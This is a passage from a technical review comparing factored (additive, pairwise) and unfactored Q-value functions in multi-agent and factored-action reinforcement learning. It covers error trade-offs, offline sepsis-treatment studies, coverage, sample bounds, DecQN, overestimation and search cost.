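For six agents with three actions each, the estimation error is $13s/N$ for the additive form and $729s/N$ for the full table. In the Climb game, the additive form's representation error is 0.58. If $s = 1$, the additive form has lower total error than the table until $N$ reaches about 1,230, which is fewer than two plays per joint action. The pairwise form, with 73 free parameters and a representation error of 0.25, has lower total error than the table until about 2,600 plays.

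| Plays per joint action | Additive | Pairwise | Unfactored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

In general, the table becomes more accurate than a factored fit after $N = s(K-p)/B$ plays. This number grows in proportion to the noise and almost in proportion to the number of joint actions. With ten agents and the same noise and representation error, the additive fit would remain more accurate for about 100,000 plays.

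The calculation doesn't explain the undertrained joint networks in Castellini and colleagues' experiments, where payoffs were noise-free. In longer tasks, noise also comes from random transitions and from errors in the next state's estimated value.

### Two limits of the calculation

A lower average error doesn't always lead to better decisions. With one play per joint action in Climb, the additive fit has a total error of 0.60, compared with 1.00 for the table. But agents using the additive fit almost always avoid A and earn 3. If the noise is normally distributed, agents using the table choose the best joint action, worth 6, about 73% of the time. The rest of the time they usually choose one worth 3, so they earn about 5.2 on average.

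The calculation also overstates how much data a neural joint learner needs. A table estimates the value of each joint action separately, whereas a network can generalise between them. If the payoffs are nearly additive, a network that takes the agents' actions as inputs may learn this from a small share of the joint actions. Its estimation error could then be far below $729s/N$, though we couldn't determine how far by counting its weights.

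### Combinations of medical treatments

Some of the clearest tests involve a single decision-maker who makes several choices at once, such as a doctor combining treatments. Each choice corresponds to one agent, but every utility can depend on the full state.

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, prove that an additive function can represent the value of a policy exactly under three conditions. Each treatment must have its own summary of the patient's state, such that

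- the summaries change independently, and each treatment affects only its own summary;
- the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one treatment and its summary;
- the policy chooses each treatment from that treatment's summary alone.

The learner doesn't need to know the summaries. The two robots in separate mazes from the previous section meet these conditions if each acts only on its own position. None of the conditions is necessary. With a discount factor of zero, for example, the joint Q is the reward, so the first and third conditions don't matter.

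When the conditions fail, the additive fit may still lead to the right treatment. Suppose two drugs each add 1 to the reward when given alone, and together add $2+\beta$, where $\beta$ measures their interaction. With equal weights, the additive fit leads to the right choice whenever $\beta \ge -1$. If $\beta = -1.5$, the fitted values are 0.875 for the combination and 0.625 for each drug alone, so the patient is given both and the reward is 0.5, when one drug alone would have given 1. The additive form therefore suits drugs that reinforce each other but not drugs that strongly counteract each other.

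Tang and colleagues also argue that factoring always reduces variance. Their proof covers a one-step problem and compares lower bounds on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. A smaller lower bound doesn't imply a smaller complexity, but the conclusion still follows because the unfactored class contains every additive function and so can fit noise at least as well. The claim is too strong for Q-learning, because the noise in the targets depends on the learner's own estimates.

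Their main experiment used a simulator of patients with sepsis, in which the doctor can give or withhold each of three treatments. Antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure, so the conditions for zero bias fail. Factored and unfactored networks learned from fixed datasets of different sizes, with ten runs per setting. When the data came from random treatment, the factored learner did better with fewer than about 5,000 patient episodes. With more data, the gap closed and the unfactored learner eventually overtook the factored one.

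The trade-off predicts this crossover, which appeared even though factoring only cuts the free parameters per state from eight to four. When the data never included the best combination of treatments, the unfactored learner did relatively poorly even with large datasets, while the factored learner could infer the combination's value from its parts. In all these runs, the researchers decided when to stop training by testing the policies in the simulator, which isn't possible with real patients.

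Both kinds of learner were also trained on hospital records from 19,287 patients, with five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors. The unfactored learner almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluids, while the factored learner, like the clinicians, did so more often. The factored policy had an estimated value of 91.6, compared with 90.3 for the clinicians, but with a standard error of 2.1, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the policy would treat patients better than the clinicians did.

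### Combinations missing from the data

*An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (Beeson, Ireland and Montana, 2024) compared factored and unfactored Q-learning on fixed data from simulated robots and mazes. Both methods used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

In the maze, 15 actuators can each be on or off, which gives 32,768 joint actions. The unfactored learner lost more performance than the factored learner as the dataset shrank, especially at 250 transitions or fewer. In a running task with six action dimensions, increasing the settings per dimension from three to six raised the number of joint actions from 729 to 46,656. The unfactored learner's performance fell notably with this increase, while the factored learner's fell only slightly.

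Beeson and colleagues attribute these results to *coverage*, because a joint action that never appears in the data may consist of individual actions that do. For example, if three switches are always either all on or all off in the data, only two of the eight joint actions appear, but each switch appears in both positions.

Estimating the utilities requires both coverage and data that vary the switches separately. From these records, even an exactly additive learner could estimate only the combined effect of the three switches, not which one mattered.

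Factoring alone also didn't make learning from fixed data work. In the maze, the factored learner did no better than random without conservative Q-learning or a similar correction. This is consistent with VDN's poor results on fixed StarCraft data. Factored learners generated all the datasets, which may have favoured tasks and behaviour that suit factoring.

Despite these limits, factoring is attractive when records are scarce. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) uses the additive form because an unfactored learner would have to estimate a separate value for each of 1,870 combinations of ventilator settings from limited records.

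### How many samples the theory requires

Recent theory extends these savings to problems with more structure than a one-move game. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where each group of actions directly controls different parts of the state, but the rewards and the rest of the dynamics need not split between the groups.

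They bound the number of samples needed to learn a model of the environment. If $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of joint actions and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error, an unfactored model needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}$$

samples to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the structure, the main term loses the factor $|A|$, apart from a change inside the logarithm. The learner also needs samples to learn each action group's effects, but it never has to try every combination of groups.

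This makes the model easier to learn but doesn't guarantee the best policy. Lee and colleagues' algorithm improves one group of actions at a time, and they prove that it reaches the global optimum if the joint Q is strictly monotonic. In the two-agent AND game, where the joint Q is monotonic but not strictly so, the algorithm can stop with both agents idle, because neither gains by acting alone.

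Other results also tie the saving to limited interaction:

- *Exploiting inter-agent coupling information for efficient reinforcement learning of cooperative LQR* (2025) studies control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Its factored method needs fewer samples than a centralised one when an agent's value function depends on only some of the agents.
- Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, prove that value functions with low *interaction rank*, roughly those in which only small groups interact, are more robust when agents act differently from the agents in the data.
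- *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) derives sample bounds for teams of language-model agents whose reward is an average of one term per agent.

These results show how much factoring can save when a task has the right structure, but not how often real tasks have it.

### One robot as a team of motors

*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) treats each action dimension of a robot as an agent. Its method, DecQN, typically gives each dimension three settings and averages one utility per dimension. A simulated dog has 38 dimensions, so DecQN needs 114 outputs, while an unfactored network would need about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$. DecQN matched strong actor-critic methods on many tasks, including the dog tasks.

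Factored and unfactored Q-networks performed about equally well on tasks with few dimensions. Factoring also made larger tasks feasible, on which the unfactored network ran out of memory.

These tasks also require little coordination within a single time step. Seyde and colleagues tested whether this matters with a version of the climbing game in which two agents push a point along different axes. DecQN did as well as the unfactored learner when the reward depended on the point's state, but often settled on a worse combination of actions when the reward depended on the agents' simultaneous actions.

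In a related game with two equally good joint actions and a penalty for mismatches, DecQN did not coordinate consistently in a single step when the penalty was high. It succeeded over many steps because both agents could see the point's velocity and choose matching pushes. Agents in SMAC have less opportunity to coordinate this way because each sees only part of the state.

### Overestimation from noisy values

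The Q-learning target uses the highest value estimate for the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest is likely to be too high. More joint actions create more chances for a large positive error.

Ireland and Montana (2024), in *REValueD*, analyse how factoring affects this *overestimation*. They assume that all joint actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between $-b$ and $b$. The highest of $K$ such errors has

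$$\text{mean } \; b\,\frac{K-1}{K+1}, \qquad \text{variance } \; \frac{4b^2K}{(K+1)^2(K+2)}$$

For six agents with three actions each, ignoring discounting, this gives:

| Form of the joint Q | Overestimation | Variance of the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | $0.997\,b$ | $0.000007\,b^2$ |
| Mean of utilities | $0.5\,b$ | $0.025\,b^2$ |
| Sum of utilities | $3\,b$ | $0.9\,b^2$ |

Averaging utilities therefore halves the overestimation but increases the variance, and adding them increases both. The unfactored value varies very little because the highest of 729 bounded errors is almost always close to $b$.

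These results depend heavily on the assumed noise. A mean and a sum of the six utilities can represent exactly the same functions, since multiplying every utility by six turns the mean into the sum. They differ in the table only because each utility is assumed to have errors of the same size in both cases, as large as the errors in a full joint value.

Factoring can reduce overestimation when the errors come from limited data. Suppose again that all joint actions are equally good, and that each is played ten times with normal noise of variance 1. An unfactored table then overestimates the best value by about 1.0, and the additive least-squares fit by about 0.10. The additive fit's highest value also varies less, because the fit pools data across joint actions. Ireland and Montana's assumption describes errors that a network makes for other reasons, which factoring may not reduce.

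Other work finds that both factored and unfactored learners overestimate values. For unfactored values, *QSIM* (2026) proves an upper bound on the overestimation that grows with the square root of the number of agents. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) shows that mixing networks overestimate because each agent maximises a noisy utility, and argues that the error can build up during training.

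To reduce the variance, REValueD trains ten networks and averages their utilities before choosing the highest. This also reduces the overestimation, because averaging cancels some of the errors before the maximum is taken. With three actions per dimension, the overestimation falls from $0.5b$ to about $0.15b$. Ireland and Montana state that their method divides the variance by ten but leaves the overestimation unchanged. Their proof doesn't match their algorithm, because it takes the highest value in each network and then averages.

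The ensemble raised DecQN's score from 605 to 833 on a humanoid standing task with 21 action dimensions, and from 626 to 751 on the dog's running task. Adding a penalty on large changes to individual utilities, meant to improve credit assignment, raised these scores further, to 916 and 821. The ensemble reduces both overestimation and variance, so we can't tell from these scores which reduction mattered more.

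### The cost of finding the best joint action

Factoring also reduces the computation needed to find the best joint action. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, an unfactored learner that checks every joint action compares $k^n$ values. With an additive or monotonic form, each agent compares its own $k$ utilities, for a total of $nk$. Pairwise forms fall in between. If eight agents with six actions each form a chain, dynamic programming can find the best joint action by examining 36 combinations for each of the seven links, or 252 in total. *PairVDN* also uses dynamic programming to search its pairwise terms.

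This saving is separate from the gain in accuracy. Even with unlimited data and perfect estimates, an unfactored learner would still have to search over joint actions. A team can also search with little computation without an additive or monotonic value function. The method in *Meta-Black-Box-Optimization through Offline Q-function Learning* (2025) chooses action dimensions one after another, as ACE does with agents. This takes about $nk$ evaluations and is consistent with ordinary Q-learning targets.

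Search time and memory use matter most in large problems. In the 15-actuator maze of Beeson and colleagues, the unfactored learner took 34 minutes to train and used 1,728 MB of graphics memory, compared with 4 minutes and 246 MB for the factored one. On the dog tasks, there are too many joint actions to list.

Factored learners do better even in small problems, where faster search over joint actions can't be the reason. The mazes of Sunehag and colleagues had only 64 joint actions, and the sepsis simulator had eight. Tang and colleagues' released code for the simulator still computes the value of every joint action and is slower than the unfactored baseline, so the factored learner's advantage on small datasets must come from how it learns.
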